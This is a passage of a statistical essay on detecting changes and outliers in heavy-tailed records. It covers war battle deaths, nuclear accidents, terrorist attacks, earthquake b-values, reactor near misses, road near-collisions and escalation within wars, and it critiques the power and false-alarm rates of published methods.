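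The confidence curve is near zero at the best date. All the dates where it is below 0.95 form a 95 per cent confidence set, which need not be a single stretch of years. For the 95 wars the curve is lowest at 1950, but 1939 and 1965 are also likely. Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the break could have been in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War. Because the method assumes there was a break, it would give a best date even for a record in which nothing had changed, so the test for a change has to come first.

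### Several breaks at once

Both of these analyses allow only one break. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020) allow any number in *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, the published version of their earlier paper. Their method divides the record into segments and compares the whole distribution of sizes in each, without assuming a power law. Extra breaks always improve the fit, so the method adds a penalty for each one. They set the penalty in two ways, mBIC and CROPS, and trust a break most when it appears with both.

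In the Correlates of War data, with all four kinds of war pooled, they found breaks in 1913 and 1946. Dividing deaths by world population added 1883 and 1994 as candidates, though the two penalties did not fully agree. A second data set, compiled by the political scientist Kristian Gleditsch, gave less consistent dates, including some in the 1840s and the mid-1930s, but showed a clear break in 1994 after they divided deaths by population. Breaks also cluster around the 1830s across all the data sets and subsets.

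Breaks in 1913 and 1946 mark off a very violent period with calmer ones before and after. They don't necessarily mean a lasting decline, because the years after 1946 may resemble the 19th century. The list includes both civil wars and wars between states, so a growing share of civil wars could also produce a break.

Fagan and colleagues tested many methods on simulated records before choosing theirs. Each record had 600 events, with α at 2.05 for the first 300 and 2.55 for the rest, which is a ratio of 1.48 in θ. If the date of the break were known, about 104 events on each side would be enough to detect a change of that size. Detecting a change was therefore easy, but most methods found the wrong number of breaks. The table shows how often the breaks found by the two best methods were near the true one.

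| Distance from the true break | CROPS | mBIC |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 3% | 2% |
| Within 3 events | 17% | 9% |
| Within 5 events | 24% | 13% |
| Within 8 events | 32% | 17% |

Eight events cover about three years on their pooled list. On Clauset's list of 51 wars they would cover 28 years.

A longer record would not date the break much more precisely, because only the events near the break carry information about exactly where it lies. An approximation from the econometrician Jushan Bai, which does not depend on the length of the record, puts the 95 per cent interval at about 11/(ln r)² events on either side of the best date, where r is the ratio of the two tail indices. That is 72 events each way for the simulated change, and 21 wars, or about 75 years, each way for Hjort's ratio of 2.06. The interval around 1965 therefore runs from the 19th century to the end of the data.

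### Does finding no break mean there was none?

Fagan and colleagues claim that when mBIC finds no clear break, "we may be confident that no change point is present". This is hard to accept, because in their own simulations mBIC reported at least one break in 44 to 45 per cent of records that had no change. A method with so many false alarms should miss fewer real changes, but it can still miss a good number.

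If θ changed by a factor of 1.5 with 25 wars on each side, even a test given the date of the break, with a 44 per cent false-alarm rate, would miss the change about a quarter of the time. At the usual 5 per cent rate it would miss it about 70 per cent of the time. The simulations also included pairs of segments whose exponents differed by 0.1, such as 1.65 and 1.75. mBIC tends to report no break in these records, which is a miss because each contains one, though Fagan and colleagues count this tendency as a strength.

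The claim affects how they read the Correlates of War list of non-state wars. They found no break in it and suggest that the mechanism behind these wars may have stayed the same. But the list has only about 60 wars, so even if the date of a break were known and split the list in half, a test would reliably detect only a change as large as a doubling or halving of θ.

CROPS has the opposite fault, reporting three or more breaks in about 64 per cent of records in which nothing had changed. Requiring the two methods to agree removes many of these false breaks but makes missing a real one more likely.

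### Putting a prior on the date

Fagan and colleagues avoided naming likely dates so as not to impose a modern view of which moments mattered. *Pi-Change* (Jacobs and Chen, 2026) instead builds prior beliefs about the date into the penalty. A break at a year the user expects receives the basic penalty. The penalty rises smoothly with distance from that year, and Jacobs and Chen suggest capping the increase at about the size of the basic penalty.

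Pi-Change worked well in simulations of a week of readings from a wrist-worn activity monitor. In the hardest setting, the standard method (PELT, which Fagan and colleagues adapted) found 3.4 false breaks per record. Pi-Change found almost none when its priors were accurate, and 0.15 per record when their expected break times were one to two hours off.

Jacobs and Chen applied the method to the Correlates of War data, expecting breaks at 1914 and 1939 with a spread of 10 years. It found breaks at 1913 and 1946 and dropped several others that the standard method had found. This is weaker support than it looks, because their formula put later breaks at a disadvantage from the start. A break in 1946 incurs about 22 per cent of the extra penalty, one in 1950 about 45 per cent, one in 1965 about 97 per cent and one in 1994 all of it.

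The prior also came from the data. People regard 1914 and 1939 as turning points largely because of how many died in the wars that began then, and those deaths are in the record being tested. Using those dates as a prior counts the same evidence twice. Pi-Change gives no margin of error for its dates, and the simulations did not use heavy-tailed data.

### Combining wars with other evidence

At Pinker's suggestion, Cunen and Hjort added a second source, counts of the word "anti-war" in Google's collection of scanned books, reasoning that a moral shift against war would show up both in books and in deaths. They used only the years after 1914 because the word hardly occurs before then. The word counts alone put the break in 1962, with 1927 and 1971 also plausible. Combining their likelihood with the one from the wars moved the best date from 1950 to 1965. The date stayed at 1965 when they gave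 the books only a fifth of the weight.

The method adds information only if both series broke at the same time for the same reason, which Cunen and Hjort call a strong assumption. It is especially doubtful here because the Vietnam War produced a large anti-war movement and many books about it, so a rise in the word's use during the 1960s could be a reaction to that war rather than a sign that later wars would be smaller. Cunen and Hjort warn that in the worst case a soft source only adds noise to good data.

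The table lists the dates together.

| Study | Data | Best date or dates |
|---|---|---|
| Hjort | 51 wars between states, tail only | 1965 |
| Nygård and colleagues | 95 wars between states, all sizes | 1950 |
| Cunen and Hjort | The same 95 wars and the word "anti-war" | 1965 |
| Fagan and colleagues | All Correlates of War lists, raw deaths | 1913 and 1946 |
| Jacobs and Chen | The same lists, wars with at least 1,000 deaths, priors at 1914 and 1939 | 1913 and 1946 |

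These five findings all rely on the Correlates of War data, and the largest wars are the same in every row, so the findings are not independent.

### Getting a date from outside the record

A tester can avoid the loss of statistical power that comes from searching for the break by choosing its date from evidence other than the sizes of wars. The year 1945 comes closest to meeting this standard, because nuclear weapons and the United Nations both date from then, but the tail exponent is almost the same before and after it.

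People often explain the date of a break only after it has been chosen. When Hjort published his result, Pinker replied that 1965 made sense because attitudes to war were changing around then. That may be true, but he could probably have found an equally fitting explanation for 1950 or 1975.

Spagat and colleagues make a fuller historical case for 1950. They cite political scientists and historians who see the Korean War as the point where the United States and the Soviet Union learned to manage their rivalry. Each side had tried to overturn the status quo in Korea and failed with heavy losses, and the idea of a deliberately limited war took hold among American planners. But Spagat and colleagues gathered this evidence after three statistical studies had pointed to 1950, so 1950 does not fully count as a date fixed in advance.

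Their test still holds up fairly well. They used the Project Mars wars instead, many of which the earlier searches did not include, and they tested how often wars begin rather than how large they are. The G statistic for the fall in frequency was 11.6, which exceeds 8.7, so the result would be significant at the 5 per cent level even if they had chosen 1950 by searching the Mars list.

Another option is to hold out data, choosing the date with one set of wars and testing it on another. With so few wars, this leaves little data for the test. If θ rose by a factor of 2.06 in 1965, using half of the 51 wars to find the date and the other half to test it would detect the change only about 37 per cent of the time, and less often if the first half gave the wrong date.

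New wars are the cleanest test of a break date, because nobody could have used them to choose it. Hjort's data end in 2003. Adding only the war in Ukraine to his later group, counted at 200,000 battle deaths, lowers the difference from 2.3 standard errors to 1.9, which would not be significant even if the date had been fixed in advance. A higher death toll would lower the difference further.

A researcher who has to search for the date should report every date, list, threshold and population adjustment tried, since each is another chance to find a break. Van Weezel reports results for every possible break year, so readers can see how much the answer depends on the choice. Suppose someone tested 1945, 1950 and 1965 and reported only 1965, with a test statistic of 5.3. The result would appear significant against the single-date cut-off of 3.84, but testing three dates raises the cut-off to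 5.7.

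## Testing whether the largest event belongs to the fitted tail

The results of tests for a break in the war record depend largely on a few enormous wars, and the tests all assume that the same process produced these wars and the smaller ones. If a different mechanism produced the World Wars, the tail index θ fitted to the other wars would be of little use for estimating how soon to expect another war of that size. That mechanism could also grow stronger or weaker without any change in θ.

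### Sornette's dragon kings

Sornette (2009), in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, uses the term "dragon king" for an extreme event that does not belong to the same distribution as the rest. "King" refers to royal fortunes, which can be far larger than the distribution of everyone else's wealth would predict, and "dragon" to an animal unlike any other. A black swan, by contrast, is an extreme event from the same tail as the others. On this view, a huge war starts like other wars and happens to keep going.

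Sornette's proposed mechanism is positive feedback, in which an event's growth makes further growth more likely. The Nasdaq share index falls by 10 per cent in a day about once every 1,000 trading days. If daily falls were independent, three in a row would happen about once in four million years. Yet markets have had many crashes of that size in recent decades. Sornette argues that losses on one day help cause losses on the next, as investors imitate one another and automatic strategies sell as prices fall.

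His best evidence comes from an experiment, because the researchers controlled the feedback. They gave rats a drug that causes seizures by strengthening the coupling between neurons. In nine rats on a low dose, the seizure energies followed a power law. In 19 rats on a high dose, the power law remained, but a bump of unusually large seizures appeared at its end. The evidence from earthquakes is weaker. Some seismologists find too many large earthquakes on particular faults, but others reply that the excess disappears when the data are pooled across faults.

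Sornette lists wars among his examples of ordinary power laws, with a θ of about 0.4, and does not claim that they have dragon kings.

### The gap between the two largest events

The simplest test compares the largest event with the second largest. A power law has the same shape above any starting point, so we can treat the second-largest event as a new threshold. The largest event is then a single draw from the tail above it, and:

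P(largest ≥ r × second largest) = r^(−θ)

At θ = 0.53, the deadliest war kills at least ten times as many people as the second deadliest 30 per cent of the time. The ratio r between the two death tolls has to reach 20^(1/θ), about 285, to be significant at the 5 per cent level.

On the Correlates of War list, the Second World War killed 16.6 million soldiers and the First about 8.6 million, a ratio of 1.9. Other counts put the ratio nearer 2.5, and the fitted tail would produce a ratio at least that large 62 per cent of the time. To stand out from the First World War, the Second would have had to kill about 2.4 billion soldiers, roughly the world's population at the time.

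The table shows how much the test depends on θ. The last column gives the chance that the test would detect a feedback that multiplied the size of the largest event by ten.

| Events | Tail index θ | Gap needed for significance | Power against a tenfold amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wars between states | 0.53 | 285 times | 17% |
| Epidemics since 1960 | 1.05 | 17 times | 56% |
| Terrorist attacks | 1.4 | 8.5 times | 100% |
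| Daily share returns | 3 | 2.7 times | 100% |

For wars, 80 per cent power would require an amplification of about 190 times. A longer record would not help, because the formula does not depend on the number of events. Another world war is plausible because the tail is very heavy, and for the same reason it is nearly impossible to show that a world war was abnormal.

### Using the rest of the tail

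The gap test treats θ as known. Pisarenko and Sornette (2011), in *Robust Statistical Tests of Dragon-Kings beyond Power Law Distributions*, get around this by comparing the top gaps with all the others. Their DK-test works as follows:

1. Rank the events from largest to smallest and take the logarithm of each size.
2. Find the gap between each event and the next one down, and multiply the gap below the k-th largest event by k. Under a power law, all these scaled gaps have the same average, 1/θ.
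3. Divide the average scaled gap for the r suspected dragon kings by the average for the rest.
4. Compare the result with an F distribution with 2r and 2(n − r) degrees of freedom, where n is the number of events.

The test doesn't require knowing θ in advance, because θ can be estimated from the remaining events. For the Second World War among Clauset's 51 wars, the p-value is about 0.7. Because θ has to be estimated from the other 50 wars, the largest war would need to be about 340 times the size of the second largest to be significant, rather than 285 times.

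Another method, the U-test, fits the tail without using the exact sizes of the suspected outliers, then calculates how often an event of a given rank would be at least as large as the one observed. At θ = 0.53, the largest of 51 wars would be at least as deadly as the Second World War 57 per cent of the time.

Pisarenko and Sornette applied both tests to city sizes, using a 10 per cent significance level. London just qualified as a dragon king under the U-test, with a p-value of 0.098. It qualified under the DK-test only when they compared the gap below London with at least five of the gaps that followed. In Russia, Moscow and Saint Petersburg qualified under the DK-test, but no city did under the U-test. They also remark that a log-normal distribution might fit the Russian cities better, in which case the DK-test would not apply.

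Janczura and Weron (2011), in *Black swans or dragon kings?*, use a confidence interval. They fit a power law to the largest tenth of the observations, leaving out the top 1 per cent so that possible outliers can't influence the fit. They then calculate how far the share of events above a given size could differ from the fitted line by chance, and any event outside that range is a candidate dragon king. The calculation relies on a normal approximation, which is poor for the largest event, and their simulations check the fourth largest instead.

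Their main finding is that the test's result depends heavily on the fitted curve. They simulated samples of 1,000 observations from two distributions with power-law tails, then fitted a stretched exponential, which has a lighter tail. At a nominal 5 per cent level, the test flagged the fourth-largest observation in 52 to 56 per cent of samples, although it came from the same distribution as the rest of the sample.

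Real data gave the same result. An earlier study of insured losses from American catastrophes in the 1990s suggested that Hurricane Andrew and the Northridge earthquake were outliers, but it fitted its curve to all the losses. When Janczura and Weron fitted only the tail, with θ at 0.97, neither was an outlier, and nor was the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center. They call such outliers, or dragon kings, "a model dependent feature". They did find some, notably in Australian electricity prices, where buyers who can't store power will bid very high prices for it.

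### How several outliers hide one another

The gap test can miss an outlier when another event is nearly as large, a problem statisticians call masking. This matters for wars in particular, because if the two World Wars were both dragon kings of similar size, the gap between them would be small and the test would not flag the larger one.

Testing the two World Wars together avoids the problem. The First World War killed about seven times as many soldiers as the third-largest war on the list, the one between Iran and Iraq. The probability that both World Wars exceed the third war by at least that factor is 7^(−2θ), or 13 per cent. The DK-test with two suspects gives a p-value of about 0.31, so the World Wars are also unremarkable as a pair.

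The opposite error is swamping, in which a genuine outlier causes ordinary events to be classed as outliers too. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (Wheatley and Sornette, 2015) compares procedures that try to avoid both errors. An inward test begins with the largest event, removes it if it is an outlier, and moves on to the next largest. An outward test begins with, say, the tenth largest event and moves up until it finds an outlier, then counts every larger event as an outlier too. A third approach fits a mixture of a power law and a separate cluster of large events, and tests whether including the cluster improves the fit.

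The table shows how often each procedure found at least one outlier in simulated records of 50 events, at a 10 per cent significance level.

| Procedure | No outliers | One outlier | Five clustered outliers | Five spread-out outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inward | 10% | 64% | 4% | 95% |
| Outward | 11% | 30% | 91% | 96% |
| Mixture | 14% | 9% | 95% | 63% |

The inward test detects the cluster poorly because it starts by testing the largest event alone. About a quarter of records with no outliers contain an event that large, so the test usually stops there, without taking into account that there are five such events. The outward test works up from the ordinary events and reaches the gap below the cluster first. The mixture model is excellent at finding clusters but useless for a single outlier. Because no procedure detects every kind of outlier well, a researcher has to guess what the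 outliers look like before choosing one.

The outliers in these simulations were also enormous by the standards of war. With θ = 0.53 and Clauset's threshold of 7,061 deaths, the single outlier corresponds to a war that kills 3.8 billion people, and the cluster corresponds to five wars that kill about 88 million each.

The outlier test is also reliable only if the smaller events follow a power law. In records of 30 events whose true tail was somewhat heavier than the model allowed, a standard check failed to reject the model about half the time. In the records that passed, a test for three outliers would have had a false-alarm rate of 30 to 50 per cent instead of 10.

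### Nuclear accidents

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, built a database of 174 accidents at nuclear facilities from 1946 to 2014 and estimated the cost of each, counting every death as 6 million dollars. For accidents costing at least 20 million dollars, they studied frequency and severity separately.

The number of accidents per reactor fell from the 1970s and dropped sharply after Chernobyl in 1986. A model with separate trends before and after Chernobyl fits better than a single trend, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. Since then the rate has been roughly stable, at an estimated 0.002 to 0.003 accidents per reactor per year, or about one a year worldwide.

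Severity changed at a different time. The median cost fell from 283 million dollars before 1980 to 77 million afterwards, but the tail became much heavier, with θ at about 0.55. They link this to the reforms that followed the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, which may have suppressed moderate accidents but left the worst ones possible. The test comparing the 44 earlier accidents with the 59 later ones gives a p-value of 0.015, which is too small because they chose 1980 partly by looking at a plot of the same costs. Better reporting of small accidents could explain the lower median, but it can't explain the heavier tail because it would make the tail look lighter.

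The evidence for dragon kings among nuclear accidents comes mostly from the amount of radiation released. On a logarithmic scale where each step is a tenfold increase, the accidents between 2 and 5 follow a power law. Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima, and Kyshtym (Soviet Union, 1957) lie between 7 and 8. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that above about 5, one failure sets off another and the accident becomes uncontrollable.

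Wheatley and Sornette ran several tests on these four accidents. The p-values depend on the test and on how many accidents it includes.

| Test | Largest 20 accidents | Largest 15 accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Outward (needs less than 0.03) | 0.67 | 0.015 |
| DK-test | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Inward | 0.84 | 0.48 |

They rely on the mixture result for 15 accidents, arguing that the four points form a cluster and that the other tests are weak at detecting clusters. Their simulations support that, but they picked the test after seeing the cluster. The mixture test also gives false alarms in about 16 per cent of small records instead of the intended 10. Wheatley and colleagues report a p-value of 0.04 for the same model with the same parameter estimates. I think this evidence, together with a plausible mechanism, suggests a separate class of accident but falls well short of proof.

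The evidence is even weaker for costs. The DK-test on the three most expensive accidents gives p-values around 0.1, and Wheatley and colleagues admit that the largest costs appear to continue along a straight line.

Whether the largest event belongs to the fitted tail matters for planning. They estimate that one year in a hundred would bring more than $54 billion in damage if the accident rate is low and there are no dragon kings, and more than $332 billion if the rate is high and the largest accidents have a heavier tail.

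### An attack the size of September 11

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed 2,749 people in New York. The next deadliest event in the RAND-MIPT terrorism database, the 2007 truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, killed about 500. A fitted tail with θ = 1.4 produces a gap that wide 9 per cent of the time. The result depends on the database. The Global Terrorism Database includes a 1994 massacre in Rwanda that killed 1,180 people, and with its figures the chance is about 20 per cent.

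In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) estimated the probability of at least one attack as large as September 11 between 1968 and 2007. They removed that attack from the 13,274 deadly events in the RAND-MIPT database so that it could not influence the fit. They then resampled the remaining events 10,000 times, fitted a tail to each sample, and averaged the resulting probabilities.

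A short calculation comes close to their answer. There were 994 events with at least ten deaths. At θ = 1.4, the chance that a given one kills 2,749 or more people is (2,749/10)^(−1.4), or about 1 in 2,600. The expected number of such events is therefore 0.38, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.38), or 32 per cent.

| Tail model | Chance of at least one such attack | 90 per cent interval |
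|---|---|---|
| Power law, threshold fixed at ten deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, threshold estimated each time | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

The data could not distinguish between the three kinds of curve, so Clauset and Woodard report an estimate from each. Even the lowest is too high to call the attack an outlier. Their estimate was 53 per cent using the Global Terrorism Database and 48 per cent using the attacks before 1998, which were mainly international.

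These figures show that an ordinary process could have produced the attack, but not that it did. With 994 events and θ at 1.4, an attack would have had to kill about 37,000 people for its probability to fall below 1 per cent, the level at which Clauset and Woodard would call it unlikely. The test would miss any special mechanism that produced a smaller attack.

The estimate can also depend heavily on the threshold. For attacks in rich countries, it is 3 per cent when the method chooses the threshold and 22 per cent when the threshold is fixed at ten deaths. In *Editorial*, which introduces the responses published alongside the study, Paddock (2013) notes that some discussants doubted whether terrorist attacks are independent draws from one distribution. Their doubt is reasonable, since the number of deadly attacks per year rose twentyfold between 1999 and 2006, mostly because of Iraq and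 Afghanistan.

### Choices made after seeing the data

Pisarenko and Sornette choose both the threshold and the number of suspect events "by visual inspection". As with a search for a break date, trying several options raises the false-alarm rate. If every event comes from the same power law, the scaled gaps in the DK-test are independent, so testing each of the five largest gaps at the 10 per cent level will flag at least one as abnormal 41 per cent of the time.

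Wheatley and Sornette propose repeating the test while raising the threshold one event at a time, and accepting an outlier only if about n/10 consecutive tests reject the power law, where n is the number of events in the sample. This protects against a rejection that appears only at a particular threshold, but not against choosing the type of test or the data set after looking at the plot.

Wheatley and Sornette's own study of epidemics shows that a change over time can also look like a dragon king. They fitted a tail to epidemics since 1960 with at least 300 deaths and found θ = 1.05. They then compared the great epidemics of the earlier 20th century with that tail, and classed all 14 epidemics with more than 10,000 deaths as outliers. But 13 of those happened before 1960, and they credit sanitation, vaccines and antibiotics with largely eradicating such events. Old epidemics would stand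 out against a newer, safer record even if no special mechanism had amplified them.

The smallest of the 14, a cholera outbreak in Egypt in 1947 that killed 10,276 people, shouldn't stand out. Its reported p-value is 0.002, but at θ = 1.05, one epidemic in 41 above the threshold should be at least that large, so a sample of 168 should contain about four. The 1918 influenza, which killed some 50 million people, is far harder to fit into the modern tail. The chance of an epidemic at least that large among 168 is about 1 in 1,800. But the modern tail is too light, because the database mostly leaves out pandemics and does not include AIDS, which has killed about 36 million people.

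## Learning about large events from small ones and near misses

Tests for a change in the tail have few large events to work with, but small wars, tremors and near collisions are plentiful. If one power law covers both small and large events, the small ones carry the same information about the tail index θ, so a researcher can lower the threshold to collect more data. At θ = 0.53, a threshold ten times lower multiplies the sample by 10^0.53, or about 3.4. Detecting a rise in θ by a factor of 1.5 would then take about 100 years of wars on each side of a known date instead of 340. A threshold a thousand times lower would reduce this to about nine years on each side.

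Small events can help estimate the frequency of large ones only if the same process produces both, and wars stop meeting that condition not far below the threshold of Clauset's power law. Extended down to 1,000 deaths, the power law predicts 144 wars, but the list has only 95, so it doesn't fit the smaller wars. A power law fitted to all 95 would put the frequency of a war as deadly as the Second World War anywhere from once every 50 years to once every 220, depending on the sizes of the smaller wars, and that range is too wide to be of much use.

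A bend can distort a comparison between two periods even if both have one, because the bend can move. A change in scale alone can then make the tail look lighter. If better medicine halved the deaths in every war, fewer of the recorded wars would come from the flat part of the curve, so the estimate of θ from a list that reaches below the bend would rise.

A reform can also affect small events but not large ones, as may have happened at nuclear plants after Three Mile Island. Someone who tracked only moderate accidents there would have reported a clear success.

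### Earthquakes

The case for learning from small events is strongest in seismology. Under the Gutenberg–Richter law, the number of earthquakes falls by a constant factor with each step in magnitude, and the b-value measures how steeply it falls. At b = 1, the usual value, there are ten times as many earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more as of magnitude 6 or more. Magnitude is already logarithmic, so b plays the same role as θ. A region that averages one earthquake of magnitude 6 or more per decade has about a thousand of magnitude 3 or more per decade.

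In laboratory experiments, the b-value falls as the stress on a rock increases. Many seismologists have therefore looked for a drop in the b-value of small earthquakes as a warning of a large one, and many have reported finding it, often from samples that were far too small. Kamer (2014), in *Minimum sample size for detection of Gutenberg-Richter's b-value*, simulated earthquake catalogues with known b-values to find how many events it takes before the estimates for two values stop overlapping.

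| Difference in b | Earthquakes needed |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 95 |
| 0.3 | 176 |
| 0.2 | 478 |
| 0.1 | 2,345 |

The formula for θ gives similar answers, for example 472 events on each side for a rise in b from 1.0 to 1.2. Yet the studies that Kamer lists used samples of 25 to 68. With 50 earthquakes in each window, a comparison has 80 per cent power only if b rises from 1 to about 1.75 or falls to about 0.57.

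Small samples should produce false alarms only 5 per cent of the time, but published drops in b are too common for that. Marzocchi, Spassiani and colleagues (2019) found one reason in *How to be fooled searching for significant variations of the b-value*. They simulated 10,000 years of earthquakes, 3.7 million in total, with b fixed at 1. They then examined the earthquakes that came before each large one, within 30 kilometres, as a seismologist would. The estimated b was significantly below 1 in 23 per cent of these samples.

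In the simulation, b looks low in windows that end in a large earthquake, even though it never changed, because of how the windows were chosen. The estimate of b depends on the average magnitude, so one strong earthquake in a window lowers it. In the simulation, as in reality, a strong earthquake also triggers more earthquakes than a weak one, and any of those may be the large one. Windows that end in a large earthquake are therefore more likely to contain an earlier strong one. Starting the long peace just after the Second World War is the same mistake, except that the period begins just after a large event instead of ending with one. Marzocchi and colleagues advise using at least a thousand earthquakes, or comparing the real record with simulations that include the clustering and keep b constant.

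In one study, researchers split simulated catalogues of 1,000 earthquakes into five parts and removed some of the smallest events from one part, as a gap in the instrument network would. The whole catalogue usually still passed a test for the Gutenberg–Richter law, but in the incomplete part the estimate of b, which measures how common small earthquakes are relative to large ones, was significantly too low about 70 per cent of the time. A good fit to the whole record is therefore weak evidence that each period within it is complete, and lists of wars surely have the same problem.

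The conventional estimate of b also comes out too low in real catalogues from California, Italy and New Zealand, according to *Improve the estimate of the b-value in regional catalogs* (2025). Newer methods use only the increases in magnitude from one earthquake to the next, because instruments rarely miss an earthquake that is larger than the last. *Spatiotemporal Analysis for Frequency-Magnitude Distribution of Earthquakes Across Mainland China* (2026) uses such a method and reports significant drops in b before several moderate-to-large earthquakes. The study acknowledges that it found these drops in hindsight and that a forecast would have to pass a test on an independent catalogue.

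The proposed foreshock traffic-light system tracks b after a moderate or large earthquake. The value usually rises among ordinary aftershocks, and a fall suggests that a larger earthquake may follow. The system classified 58 past sequences with 95 per cent accuracy, but such results depend on the completeness of the catalogue, the number of events and the choice of window, according to *Models and Measures of Statistical Physics and Sociophysics for Fracture Mechanics* (2026).

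Small earthquakes are much more useful for predicting when and where later earthquakes will occur than how large they will be. *How to quantify earthquake predictability?* (Zhuang and Sornette, 2026) attributes most of the known predictability in time and space to clustering and to differences between places. In the standard clustering model, an earthquake's magnitude doesn't depend on earlier earthquakes. In the terms used for wars, small earthquakes provide a good deal of information about the arrival rate λ and rather little about whether θ has changed.

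### Near misses at nuclear reactors

A near miss is a large event that stopped early, unlike a small earthquake, which is a complete event. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has collected near misses since 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. For each equipment failure or unplanned shutdown, analysts identify which safeguards still worked and use a model of the plant to calculate the probability that those would have failed too. This is the conditional probability of core damage, in which the reactor fuel overheats and starts to break up. An event counts as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

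In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a cavity through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission put the conditional probability of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

Adding up these probabilities over a period gives the expected number of core-damage accidents, even if none occurred. Suppose a regulator records 500 precursors, of which 450 had a one in 100,000 chance of leading to core damage, 45 had a one in 1,000 chance, and 5 had a one in 20 chance. They add up to 0.30 expected accidents. The five most serious account for 83 per cent of the total, so the estimate is about as uncertain as a count of seven events. Detecting a halving of the accident rate would take about three such records, compared with 77 if the regulator counted only accidents.

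That is a large gain, but 500 precursors have shrunk to seven, because the probabilities have a heavy tail of their own.

The probabilities also come from a model, which must correctly represent how safeguards depend on each other. If three safeguards each fail independently once in 100 demands, all three fail together once in a million demands. If a flood or fire disables all three once in 1,000 demands, they fail together about a thousand times as often. The tsunami at Fukushima disabled several safeguards at once. Near misses reveal little about this kind of failure until one of them involves it, and such failures could also produce a dragon king.

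### Why reports of near misses rise after an accident

Nobody can hide a core melt at a commercial reactor, but a near miss is counted only if someone notices it, recognises what it was and decides to report it. All three become more likely after an accident, because staff know the early signs, managers ask for reports, inspectors visit more often, and regulators broaden the reporting rules. The number of reports can therefore rise while the plants are getting safer.

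Suppose an industry has 100 near misses a year and reports 20 of them, then starts reporting 40 per cent after an accident. If safety hasn't changed, the count doubles to 40, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 years at the old rate. If the industry has halved its near misses, the count stays at 20 and doesn't show the improvement. Collecting more reports makes this worse, because the test then gives stronger evidence of a change in the number of reports, which may not reflect a change in safety.

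Increased reporting raises the number of recorded near misses but makes the average one look less dangerous, because people probably reported the most alarming ones already and the extra reports are mostly mild. Better record-keeping distorts lists of wars in the same two ways. Counts of AI incidents are vulnerable to the same effect because they rely heavily on press coverage.

One remedy is to track events that a machine records regardless of how worried people are, such as automatic reactor shutdowns. Another is to film everything.

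### Close encounters on the road

Road engineers can estimate the crash rate at a junction from near misses, without waiting for crashes. Cameras measure the time gap between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it, and a gap of zero is a collision. The engineers fit an extreme value model to the shortest gaps and extend it to zero.

Suppose the cameras record 100 encounters a day with a gap below two seconds, and these gaps average 1.8 seconds. If the shortfalls below two seconds follow an exponential distribution, the gap reaches zero in one encounter in 22,000, which means 1.7 crashes a year.

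This is a long extrapolation, and the result depends on the shape of the curve. The generalized Pareto distribution has a shape parameter ξ, which is zero for an exponential. If the scale is unchanged, the model predicts 36 crashes a year when ξ is 0.1, but crashes are impossible when ξ is −0.1 because the curve ends exactly at a gap of zero. One day of filming gives ξ a standard error of about 0.1, which is too large to distinguish these cases.

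After 100 days, the standard error is about 0.01 and the crash rate is known to within a factor of about 1.5 either way. Counting crashes would take about three and a half years to reach the same precision. In 2006, after filming signalled junctions in Indiana, the traffic engineers Praprut Songchitruksa and Andrew Tarko made a more favourable estimate, that three to six weeks of observation would match four years of crash counts.

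The weak point is again the assumption that near misses and crashes arise in the same way. A driver who sees the other car will brake, leaving a short gap. A driver who is asleep won't brake, and may crash without a near miss first. If many crashes happen this way, a forecast based on the gaps will be too low. But crashes at a busy junction are common enough that engineers can check the forecast against the real number within a few years, which nobody can do for world wars.

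### Escalation inside wars

In war, the equivalent of a near miss is a conflict that could have grown but didn't. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset and his co-authors divide each year's battle deaths in a conflict by the previous year's, so one long war yields several observations. Their data for 1946 to 2008 contain 1,415 of these escalation factors from civil wars and 97 from wars between states.

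In 44 per cent of cases the recorded level of fighting did not change from one year to the next, though often because the source had spread a total evenly over several years. Otherwise fighting was about as likely to grow as to shrink. Each further year of a conflict carried about a 10 per cent chance that the fighting would double and a 1 per cent chance that it would grow tenfold or more. Large civil wars were the exception and tended to calm down.

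Each simulated civil war gets a duration and a first-year death toll drawn from the record, and in each later year the toll is multiplied by a randomly drawn escalation factor. The simulated wars closely match the sizes of real civil wars. Without the escalation factors, the simulation produces too few wars of intermediate size.

Wars between states were harder to model, because 97 factors are too few to build on. So Clauset and his co-authors borrowed the factors from civil wars, removed the tendency of large wars to calm down, multiplied the first-year toll by 20 and drew two factors for each year instead of one. This version uses factors from after 1945 and reproduces the sizes of the 95 wars since 1823. I don't think the match shows that escalation works now as it did in the 19th century, because they chose the adjustments with the 95 wars in mind and note that other variations fit as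 well.

Yearly escalation might reveal a change sooner than the sizes of whole wars. If the old risk were known exactly, detecting that it had halved would take about 23 expected events. The table converts that number into years, using the rate at which factors were added to the data set.

| Change | Years needed, civil wars | Years needed, wars between states |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that fighting doubles falls from 10% to 5% | 10 | 150 |
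| Chance that fighting grows tenfold falls from 1% to 0.5% | 100 | 1,500 |

For civil wars, ten years is a large improvement. But the largest wars reach their size only through rare tenfold jumps or long runs of doublings, and a change in the jumps takes as long to detect as a change in the largest wars. The model's forecasts are also very wide. For a hypothetical civil war in the United States, China, India or Nigeria, most simulated death tolls fall between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

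Single attacks provide far more data than whole wars, but they are less closely connected to the tail of war sizes. In the simulations in *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict*, a war becomes huge when it combines unusually deadly attacks with an unusually large number of them, so attack sizes alone don't explain the largest wars. The attack records also have flaws. One widely used database enters ten deaths whenever the true number is unknown, which creates an artificial spike at ten in the Yemen data. In another, 36 per cent of the entries for Angola combine several attacks.

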